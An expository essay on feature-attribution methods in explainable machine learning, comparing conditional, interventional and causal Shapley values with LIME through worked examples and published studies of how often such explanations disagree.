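Interventional scores are averages of single-reference scores. Merrick and Taly derived this in *The Explanation Game* (2019) from the linearity of the Shapley value, which means that averaging the games averages the scores. The loan applicant scored 20 for income and 10 for savings against a reference of zeros, but 0 for income and 20 for savings against someone with the same income and no savings. If the background data consist of those two references, the interventional scores are 10 for income and 15 for savings, so savings ranks above income. Conditional scores can't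 be broken down this way, because the set of people in the comparison changes with each coalition.

### When the model ignores a feature

In this example, a model returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are either 0 or 1. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of cases. We want to explain the prediction for $(1, 1)$.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
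|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ makes it 90% likely that $x_1 = 1$ too, so the expected output rises to 0.9. The interventional version breaks that link and leaves the output at its average. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives these conditional scores:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.2$$

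The interventional scores are 0.5 and 0.

More generally, if the features agree with probability $q$, the conditional score of $x_2$ is $(q - 0.5)/2$. This score is zero when the features are independent and 0.25 when they always agree, in which case both features have the same score. If they agree only 10% of the time, $x_2$ scores −0.2, and a user would conclude that an input the model never uses had lowered the prediction.

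Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values. In the conditional game, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises the value by 0.4, so $x_2$ is not a null player and the null-player criterion does not apply to it. The claim that SHAP "satisfies the null-player criterion" is therefore true of the game but can be false of the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), whose example has two features that always agree, explains this apparent paradox by distinguishing two functions. The model takes feature values as inputs and the game takes coalitions, so a feature can affect one without affecting the other.

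Sundararajan and Najmi's stricter requirement, which they call *dummy*, is about the model itself. A feature must score zero if changing it never changes $f$, whatever the other features are. Merrick and Taly prove that interventional scores meet this requirement for any choice of background data. Conditional scores don't. When Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, the model used three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

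Symmetry has the same gap, and here it affects the interventional version too. Merrick and Taly describe a removal firm's hiring model that recommends only men who are good at lifting. The model treats its two inputs identically, and a man who lifts well has a 1 for both. But 90% of applicants are male and only half lift well, so his interventional scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Janzing and colleagues defend such results by arguing that a value further from its average does more to move the prediction away from the average. That is fair if the reader wants to compare him with the typical applicant. But it would be badly wrong to take 0.05 to mean that sex hardly matters to the model, since the model never recommends a woman.

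Conditional scores can also have the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model $f = 100x + y$, with three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 always adds one point to the output. Yet the score of $y$ is about 16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so knowing that $y = 0$ guarantees the 100 points from $x$.

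They also report that conditional scores do not add across models, which would undermine the case for additivity in random forests. This objection is weaker, because their example explains each of two models using only the feature it contains, then explains the sum using both features. If both features are players throughout, the scores do add, because conditional expectations add. For a forest, that means scoring every tree on the full list of features, including those the tree never splits on.

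### The case for intervening on the inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one in principle. They separate an applicant's real attributes from the values that someone types into the model. Observing that a person has a high income changes what we should expect their savings to be. Typing a high income into the form changes nothing else on the form. Causal theory writes this kind of outside setting as $do(X_S = x_S)$, and for the inputs of a model it gives

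$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

which is the interventional value function. The only causal assumption is that a model's inputs cause its output. Nobody needs to know whether income causes savings out in the world.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but found them hard to compute and approximated them by treating the features as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is what SHAP should compute, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately made it worse.

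Their experiments add little to this. They built linear models, defined each feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and found that interventional scores were much closer to this product than conditional scores were. For a linear model, that product is the interventional Shapley value, so the conditional scores could not have come closer.

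Merrick and Taly give a more persuasive example, a second hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the interventional scores are 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting, and the conditional scores are 0.05 each. An auditor using the conditional scores would think the firm gave equal weight to sex and lifting ability.

Fairness can also be a reason to prefer conditional scores. Suppose a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model but keeps postcode, which is closely related to it. If the auditor includes ethnicity among the features to be scored, its interventional score is zero by construction, but its conditional score is not. Kumar and colleagues trace this position to earlier auditing work by Adler and colleagues, who held that a feature influences a model if the model's other inputs carry its information. Conditional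 scores can reveal a proxy in this way, but they can't show whether a model uses the proxy or the feature it stands for. When two features always agree, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second get identical conditional scores.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), co-written by both of SHAP's creators, argues that neither version is right in general. An applicant refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so interventional scores are appropriate because they are true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's action uses a model only to learn about the patients, so conditional scores, which spread credit over related features, are appropriate because they are true to the data.

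They tested the first claim on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant they ranked the features by score, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For the linear model they used, this again follows from the algebra, since a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to its average.

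The gene experiment is better evidence because neither method does better on it by definition. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores because they assigned importance to genes the Lasso had dropped.

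Chen and colleagues also replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over similar genes. Interventional scores for the Elastic Net did about as well as conditional scores had done for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A biologist may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

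The phrase "true to the data" is also an overstatement. The conditional value function averages the model's predictions, so its scores describe how well each feature predicts the model's output. If the model has learned something false about the patients, the conditional scores will reflect that error.

Another difficulty is that conditional scores depend on which features the explanation includes, even if the model doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. The survey also recorded body mass index, but the model didn't use it. When they added it to the explanation as a fifth feature, it received a nonzero conditional score, and the scores of the other four shrank. Adding unused features doesn't change interventional scores. Kumar and colleagues observe that,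 with conditional scores, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different results because one included an extra variable.

### Choosing the people in the comparison

The interventional version still requires a choice of background data, which Merrick and Taly treat as part of the user's question. In a model of default risk, one high-income borrower had a score of 0.28 and was refused. The average score was 0.14 over all applications and 0.05 over accepted ones. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 (to two decimal places) when the borrower was compared with all applications, and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when compared with accepted ones. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most both times (0.10 and 0.11), but someone who saw only the first set of attributions would have thought the other three features irrelevant to the refusal.

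The second comparison seems clearly better for a refused applicant, who wants to know what separates them from people who got the loan. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest refining it by giving the reference person the applicant's own age and any other attribute the applicant can't change. Those features then score zero, and all the credit goes to features the applicant can change. This is sensible for advising applicants, but it would be dangerous in an audit of the lender because it would completely hide age discrimination.

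A poor choice of background data can dominate the attributions. Some methods draw values for absent features evenly from each feature's whole range. Merrick and Taly used this approach to explain a model's prediction of whether an adult with no capital gains earns more than $50,000. Capital gains scored −0.79, and no other feature's score exceeded 0.04 in magnitude. Over 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, but a value drawn evenly from the range is almost never zero, so the method compared this person with a population that mostly had large capital gains.

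Averaging over the background data can also hide differences between the single-reference scores. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 for a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons. Its contribution was strongly positive against some hours and strongly negative against others, so these cancelled out. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the single-reference scores before relying on their mean.

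Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference. Their uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley states its criteria directly about the model rather than about the game built from it. Besides linearity, dummy and symmetry, it requires that changing a feature's units (Celsius to Fahrenheit, say) does not change the scores, and that if the model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature never lowers the feature's score. Because the theorem holds for every reference input, it provides no basis for choosing one. They suggest averaging over many references when no single one stands out, which leads back to the interventional version.

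### Inputs that never occur

The interventional version separates features cleanly by running the model on inputs that combine values from two people, and some of these combinations are impossible. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the first two. To evaluate the coalition of the first two features, the method keeps their values, say 2 and 3, and draws the third from another person. The model is then run on 2, 3 and −1, although the third value can only be 6, and its training did not determine what it should output for such an input.

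This matters because models can agree on every real input and differ on the impossible ones. Return to the two yes/no features, and suppose that they always agree. The only real inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and all four of these models return 0 for the first and 1 for the second:

| Model | Interventional scores for (1, 1) | Conditional scores for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
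| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Every applicant would get the same decision from all of these models. Yet the interventional explanations differ in which feature ranks first and, in the last row, in whether $x_2$ helped or hurt.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers data that all lie on the diagonal of a square, so that two features are always equal, and functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, with an average output of zero. It proves that if a user already knows one prediction, its interventional scores add no information about the model's predictions on other real inputs. Whatever those predictions are, the off-diagonal cells can be adjusted to produce the same scores. If the data cover the whole square, the scores do rule out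 some functions.

A model's outputs on impossible inputs affect the attribution scores but never affect a real decision, so whoever controls the model can deliberately make its explanations misleading.

A defender of intervention can reply that the four models are different functions and that an explanation should show this. The reply has some force when the relationship between the two features may change. If they stop matching next year, the models will start to give different results for the same person. Interventional scores can show that risk in advance, which conditional scores cannot. The reply is weaker for a refused applicant who wants to understand a decision made this year.

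Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs, but they have to be estimated. Kumar and colleagues note that an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions. Estimating the scores directly from the training records works poorly when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of a person's values occurs in any other record, any one of them is enough to identify that person. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all features the same score, whatever the model is. Treating nearby values as matches prevents this, but in the diabetes data the scores changed with the definition of "nearby", and there was no obvious way to choose it.

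Kumar and colleagues call the choice of how to represent an absent feature a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each option is meaningful in the right context. Their reply works for someone who can say which question they are asking. Both groups agree that the problem disappears when features are independent, but few real datasets have independent features.

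### What recent work recommends

Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional scores. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional scores throughout to avoid unrealistic inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also favours them for measuring importance over a whole dataset when features are dependent. It notes that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to interventional scores, and that much recent methodological work does the same because of the causal argument. The package shapr computes conditional scores, but the 2026 paper found that it gives no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance.

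*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents both sides and allows either version in its method. It describes conditional scores as measuring how much the model depends on the information a feature carries, rather than on the feature's place in the formula. This seems the most useful short description of the difference, because a reader can apply it without knowing game theory.

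People who use the scores may prefer a variant that produces less realistic inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included one that draws each absent feature separately, so that even the absent values no longer fit together. It produces more impossible inputs than the ordinary interventional version, but fraud analysts rated it the clearest variant in the study. They were rating how easy the explanation was to follow, not whether it improved their decisions.

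Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the value function and the reference along with the scores. With that information, the auditor of the hiring model would at least have known what the two scores of 0.05 measured, but would still have had to decide what to measure.

### Whether causal value functions settle the dispute

A third group of methods looks at interventions in the world. The *do-Shapley value*, also called the causal Shapley value, uses

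$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome to be explained and $do$ now means changing the person's actual circumstances. If we raise someone's income, their savings may rise as a result, and the value function includes that effect. It excludes associations that the intervention would not produce. As *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes, all four of Shapley's criteria still hold, because only the game has changed.

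The word "interventional" causes confusion here. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's inputs, which requires no causal knowledge about the people those inputs describe. Causal Shapley values require a good deal of this knowledge, because the scores depend on the causal structure. Take the first example again, where the model is $f = x_1$, the features agree 90% of the time, and the input to explain is (1, 1). If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if both have a hidden common cause, setting $x_2$ to 1 does not affect $x_1$, and the scores are 0.5 and 0, the same as the interventional ones. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal to 1 with probability 0.9, and the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the conditional ones.

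The last case shows why it can be reasonable to credit an input that the model ignores. Suppose an employer's model uses only whether an applicant has a certificate, and attending a course usually leads to one. An applicant who asks how they came to be recommended would reasonably want to hear about the course, though an auditor who asks what the formula contains would not. Under causal scores, then, an unused input may still not be a null player, but a causal link is a better reason to give it credit than mere correlation.

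Data showing 90% agreement fit all three causal stories equally well, so they can't be used to choose between the two sets of scores. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) acknowledges that observational data alone are often insufficient. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and that the graph and the data together determine the effect of every possible intervention. It also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which rules out features that always agree. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes the need to specify causal structure as a significant obstacle to adopting such methods.

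Some methods need less information. *RelShap* (2026) uses only known rules by which one feature determines another, as a date of birth determines an age. For a model $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$ in which $X_1$ determines $X_2$, it moves half of the derived feature's interventional score to the feature that determines it. If $\alpha$ is zero, so that the model uses age and ignores date of birth, the two features get equal credit. An applicant may find this natural, since both entries record the same fact, but it would mislead a developer trying to find out which column the model uses.

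## Which criteria LIME meets, and why it disagrees with SHAP

Like SHAP, LIME has to decide what replaces an absent feature, but it then fits a linear model to the outputs instead of averaging marginal contributions. No uniqueness theorem supports that choice. LIME's scores can still be checked against each of the four criteria, though whether they meet one of them depends on how LIME weights the altered copies of the input.

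### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the LIME algorithm for inputs made of parts, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. A *mask* $z'$ has a 1 for each part we keep and a 0 for each part we remove, so every mask corresponds to a coalition.

1. Choose at random how many parts to keep, then which ones, and remove the rest.
2. Run the model on the altered copy $z$ and record the output $f(z)$. Repeat this thousands of times.
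3. Give each copy the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is the copy's distance from the original, and $\sigma$, the *kernel width*, controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the masks by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$, allowing at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. LIME picks the $K$ parts with a Lasso and then refits their coefficients.
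5. Report the coefficients as scores.

Some model behaviour cannot be explained by switching image patches on and off. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, it is responding to the colour of the whole image, and no single patch is responsible.

Tables need a different version of LIME, because a feature such as income can't be deleted from a loan application. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the public software handles numerical features by default. It cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each copy, it picks a random bin for each feature independently, then draws a value from a bell curve fitted to that bin and cut off at its edges. A feature's mask entry is 1 if the copy's value is in the applicant's bin and 0 otherwise. A copy that misses the applicant's bin on $m$ features gets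 the weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where the kernel width $\nu$ is $\sqrt{0.75d}$. The software then fits 5,000 copies by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, though the penalty makes almost no difference at this sample size.

So a "present" income is any income in the same quarter of the population, and each feature is present in only a quarter of the copies. The software also ignores correlations between features, so it queries impossible inputs, as interventional SHAP does. The weights fall so slowly that it is hard to call the neighbourhood local. A copy that matches on no feature has $m = d$ and a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, about 0.51, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

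### Which criteria hold

The fitting rule is easiest to check if we assume that LIME uses each coalition $S$ once, with output $v(S)$, and sets no limit on the number of features.

Additivity holds because least-squares coefficients are linear in the outputs and the weights do not depend on the model. Symmetry holds if a coalition's weight depends only on its size. Limiting the explanation to $K$ features can break both. With $K = 1$, symmetry fails when LIME has to give one of two interchangeable features a score and the other zero. Additivity also fails with $K = 1$, because the model $10x_1 + 9x_2$ gets scores of 10 and 0, although its two terms explained separately would get 10 and 9.

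Efficiency fails even in a simple case with three features, equally weighted coalitions, and a model that outputs 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient is then the average output with the feature present minus the average with it absent. Of the four coalitions that contain a given feature, one outputs 1, and the four without it all output 0. The coefficient is therefore 1/4, which is also the Banzhaf value, and the three scores add up to 3/4 although the model's output has risen by 1. The intercept is −1/4, so the fitted model predicts 1/2 for the input it is meant to explain, where the original model outputs 1.

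The null player criterion depends on the weights. Give coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 the weights 1, 1, 1 and 4, and let the model be $x_1x_2$, which ignores $x_3$. Solving the regression gives

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0.575, \qquad \phi_3 = 0.075$$

A linear model cannot reproduce a product. The best fit on $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone predicts too little when both are present, and the heavy weight on the full coalition means that $x_3$ is usually present then too. The regression therefore uses $x_3$ to reduce the error, which gives $x_3$ a positive score even though the model being explained does not use it.

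This cannot happen when the weights *factorise*, meaning that a coalition's weight is a product with one factor per feature. LIME's tabular weight has this form, because every miss multiplies it by the same $e^{-1/2\nu^2}$. If we rescale such weights to sum to 1, they become probabilities under which each feature is present independently, with some probability $q$. In a regression on independent inputs, the other features don't affect a coefficient, so

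$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S) \mid i \in S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S) \mid i \notin S\bigr]$$

The rest of the coalition has the same distribution in both terms, so the difference is an average of $i$'s marginal contributions, which are all zero for a null player. Garreau and von Luxburg use the same independence to prove that LIME's tabular default ignores features the model doesn't use, apart from sampling noise.

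Lundberg and Lee wrote that LIME's choices violate "local accuracy and/or consistency", without settling which. The formula shows that LIME with factorising weights satisfies consistency and violates only local accuracy. Each attribution is an average of marginal contributions, and this average cannot fall when all of them rise or stay the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which gives weights that do not factorise. In a three-word example, $\sigma = 0.5$, all eight masks are used equally often, and the empty text counts as distance 1. If the model outputs 1 when the first two words are both present and 0 otherwise, the scores are about 0.69, 0.69 and 0.05. The third word has no effect on the output, so its score should be 0. The error is small, but it shows that a non-zero score does not prove that the model uses a word.

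With factorising weights, a group $T$ with dividend $c_T$ gives each member $c_T\,q^{|T|-1}$, where the Shapley value gives $c_T/|T|$. For the loan formula from the earlier sections, with zeros as the reference, the scores are

$$\text{income: } 10 + 20q, \qquad \text{savings: } 20q, \qquad \text{postcode: } 0$$

With equal weights, $q = 1/2$ and the scores are 20, 10 and 0, which are the Shapley values. As the kernel narrows, $q$ approaches 1 and the scores approach 30 and 20, which are the drops in output when each feature is removed alone. No kernel width can match the Shapley values for every model, because interactions between two features require $q = 1/2$ and interactions among three require $q = 1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58.

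### How KernelSHAP changes the regression

KernelSHAP keeps LIME's squared error and drops the limit on features. Lundberg and Lee give each coalition the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. This forces the intercept to equal $v(\varnothing)$ and the scores to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The resulting coefficients are the Shapley values. Economists had already published an equivalent result, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledge. The proof in their supplement is incomplete according to van Batenburg, whose thesis gives a full one.

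With three features, the formula assigns 1/3 to every coalition of size one or two. These weights are equal, as in the all-or-nothing example, so the constraint alone raises each score from 1/4 to 1/3. For $x_1x_2$, KernelSHAP gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The null player $x_3$ scores zero even though the weights do not factorise, so factorising is enough to give null players a score of zero but isn't necessary.

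The weights also differ in larger problems. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a coalition of size one or nine a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of size five a weight 70 times smaller. It therefore gives inputs with almost everything removed as much weight as inputs close to the applicant, whereas LIME's weights only decrease with distance. A SHAP score is local only in the sense that it divides up one prediction, though readers often take "local" to mean the same thing for both methods.

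### What a tabular LIME score measures

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. In the tabular default, a feature's score is the model's average output when the feature lies in the applicant's bin, minus the average when it lies in any other bin. Both averages use LIME's weights, which matter less as the kernel widens. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) give similar explicit formulas for text and images, although the constants differ because LIME samples words and patches differently.

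For a linear model with coefficient $w_j$ on feature $j$, LIME's score is $w_j$ times the gap between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means. The score is therefore proportional to the coefficient, but the gap depends on the bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, its coefficient is 10 and the applicant's value is 1.9. With four bins, the applicant's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has mean 2.5. The other three means average −0.83, so the score is about 33. With five bins, the applicant's bin runs from −2 to 2. Its mean is 0 and the other means also average 0, so the score is 0. SHAP gives 19 in both cases because it uses the value itself. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this kind of test on a linear model with ten features, and changing from four bins to five pushed all ten scores close to zero.

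The bins also give a second proof that efficiency fails. Everyone who falls in the same bin on every feature gets the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if their predictions differ. Two applicants could receive identical attribution scores even though the lender approves one and refuses the other.

In some versions of LIME, the kernel width can also cause a feature that the model uses to get a score of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), analysed a simplified LIME that measures the distance between a copy and the original instead of counting missed bins. They applied it to the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with ten input features. At a width of 1, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though their coefficients are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the score of $x_2$ was zero, while that of $x_1$ was not.

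The reason is geometrical. Weighting by distance pulls the centre of the copies from the population mean $\mu$ towards the applicant's value $\xi$, and a narrower kernel pulls harder. If the centre lands exactly on the midpoint of the applicant's bin, copies inside the bin have the same average value as copies outside it, and a linear model's output shows no difference. For a bin from $q_-$ to $q_+$ and data with variance $\sigma^2$, this happens when

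$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{2\xi - q_- - q_+}{q_- + q_+ - 2\mu}$$

The right-hand side must be positive, so the only applicants affected are those whose bin midpoint lies between their own value and the mean.

This result is easy to overstate, because in the default software the weights depend on the number of missed bins, and the width then cancels out of the scores for linear models. It doesn't cancel for other models. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a non-linear model of wine quality, the score of one of the four features they plotted changed sign as they varied the width. They consider the default width reasonable because it is far from the very small values at which all scores shrink to zero.

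### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by asking 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they would count as a disagreement between methods. All but one said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

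Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* also requires a shared feature to hold the same position, *sign agreement* requires the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* requires both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and one by counting the pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

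They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on *gradients*, the rates at which a neural network's output changes with each input. They used news sentences, photographs and two tables: COMPAS, with 4,937 criminal defendants and seven features, and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they computed KernelSHAP from all 128 coalitions, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

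On the news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and rank agreement of 0.85. Agreement on the tabular data fell between the two. There was more disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression.

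These measures need to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of features. Any two lists of five of COMPAS's seven features share at least three, and two random lists share 3.6 on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 there is about what chance would produce. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be low even when two lists are similar. With about 44 words in a sentence, a random ranking would put only one word in 44 in the matching position, and inserting one word at the top of a list moves every word below it. A rank agreement under 0.1 is poor, but the explanations may still have words in common.

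LIME also differs from the SHAP family in later comparisons. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) explained tree-based models. On German Credit, its three SHAP explainers had the same top ten features, and LIME's top ten included six of them. If that study used the usual 20 features, two random lists of ten would share five on average.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared models of similar accuracy, including 27 models of wine quality from two families. On practically every input, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27. SHAP's top feature differed between models in 10–12% of comparisons across the study's two datasets. The paper interprets LIME's uniform result as a sign that the models share the true ranking. The closed-form results suggest another explanation, that LIME averages over whole quartiles and so smooths out local differences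 between the models.

LIME also varies between runs, but probably not enough to account for these gaps. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, two runs of LIME on the same input had a median rank correlation of 0.944.

### How people choose between them

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. According to the appendix, the researchers chose the defendant for each pair of methods on whom the two rankings matched best. Even so, participants said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

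When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases and otherwise chose one explanation to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and the least popular gradient method in 7.0%. SHAP's theorem seems to have had little influence on their preference. Of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP, 36% were that SHAP suits tabular data, 25% that it was familiar, and only 14% that it was a better algorithm, for instance because it was more rigorous.

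Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work, 86% either used an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve them or didn't know how to. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring a well-documented package, and five had no method. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. Fourteen people are too few to represent a profession, but their answers are hard to dismiss as carelessness, since they had no accepted test to use.

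### Different neighbourhoods

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer a reason for the disagreement. They show that each of eight methods finds the simple model $g$ that best matches $f$ on a *neighbourhood*, a distribution of altered inputs around $x$. LIME and KernelSHAP both use on/off masks and squared error, but weight the masks differently. The gradient methods make small continuous changes or shrink the whole input towards zero, and match slopes instead of outputs.

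They derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error that the best simple model makes anywhere on the input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least $\Delta$. The all-or-nothing model with three features illustrates this. If $s$ features are present, equal-weight LIME predicts $-1/4 + s/4$ and KernelSHAP predicts $s/3$. Over all eight coalitions, LIME's squared errors add up to 0.5 and KernelSHAP's to 1.67, but KernelSHAP is exact for the full and empty coalitions, where LIME is wrong.

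The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof builds a neighbourhood around an input where the explanation is wrong, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. The theorem also doesn't apply when $f$ is linear, since $\Delta$ is then zero. It rules out a method that is best on every neighbourhood, but leaves open whether one method is better on every neighbourhood that matters to a lender.

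Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and tested how well each method identified unimportant features. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that move inputs towards zero did best. When they added random noise instead, two gradient methods did best. So the two participants who wanted to settle disagreements by measuring faithfulness would first have to choose a neighbourhood for the test, and that choice could determine which method does best.

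Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by *model recovery*, which requires the explanation of a linear model to return its coefficients. With continuous features, LIME and KernelSHAP fail because they return each coefficient times the feature's value. (Han and colleagues use on/off masks here, with zero for absent features, instead of LIME's bins.) Counting this as a fault seems too harsh, because model recovery assumes that the user wants the coefficient. If the coefficient is 2 and the feature's value is 5, the coefficient is the effect of adding one more unit, while the product, 10, is the feature's contribution compared with zero.

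A better objection to masks is that they test only two values of each feature. If a model computes $\sin(x)$ and the input is $\pi$, the output is 0 whether the feature is on ($x = \pi$) or off ($x = 0$). A mask-based method therefore gives the feature a score of zero, although a slight change to $x$ would change the output.

### Error or a different question?

Suppose a lender approves a loan, output 1, only if income and savings are both in the top quarter of the population. The two are independent. An applicant with top-quarter income and bottom-quarter savings is refused. Tabular LIME, with four bins and its default width, and SHAP, with the whole population as background, give these scores:

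| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| SHAP | 0.09 | −0.16 |

LIME and SHAP give the same signs but opposite rankings, and neither has miscalculated. LIME compares incomes in the top quarter with all other incomes, while letting savings vary over the whole population. Nobody outside the top quarter of income gets a loan, so income scores highly. Half of SHAP's average is what income adds once the applicant's savings are known. This is zero, which lowers income's score.

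So the two methods do answer different questions here. But LIME also does poorly at its own stated aim, which is to describe the model near the applicant. At its default kernel width of 1.22, it gives income more weight than savings, even though with these savings the model would refuse the loan at any income. Savings gets more weight only when the width is below about 0.67, and as the width approaches zero, income scores 0 and savings −0.33. In this example, the default width gives a result much closer to a population average than to a local explanation.

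If a model is a sum of separate effects and both methods replace absent features in the same way, the linear fit is perfect under any weights, so LIME and SHAP must give identical scores. Any difference is then an error from sampling, the penalty or the limit on features. When the methods disagree, using the same replacement rule for both is a sensible first step, because it rules out the bins as a cause and leaves interactions between features as the main legitimate one. The evidence that this would make their scores agree in practice is mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP gave similar explanations in Han and colleagues' experiments. In Krishna and colleagues' study, they did so on photographs but not on news sentences.

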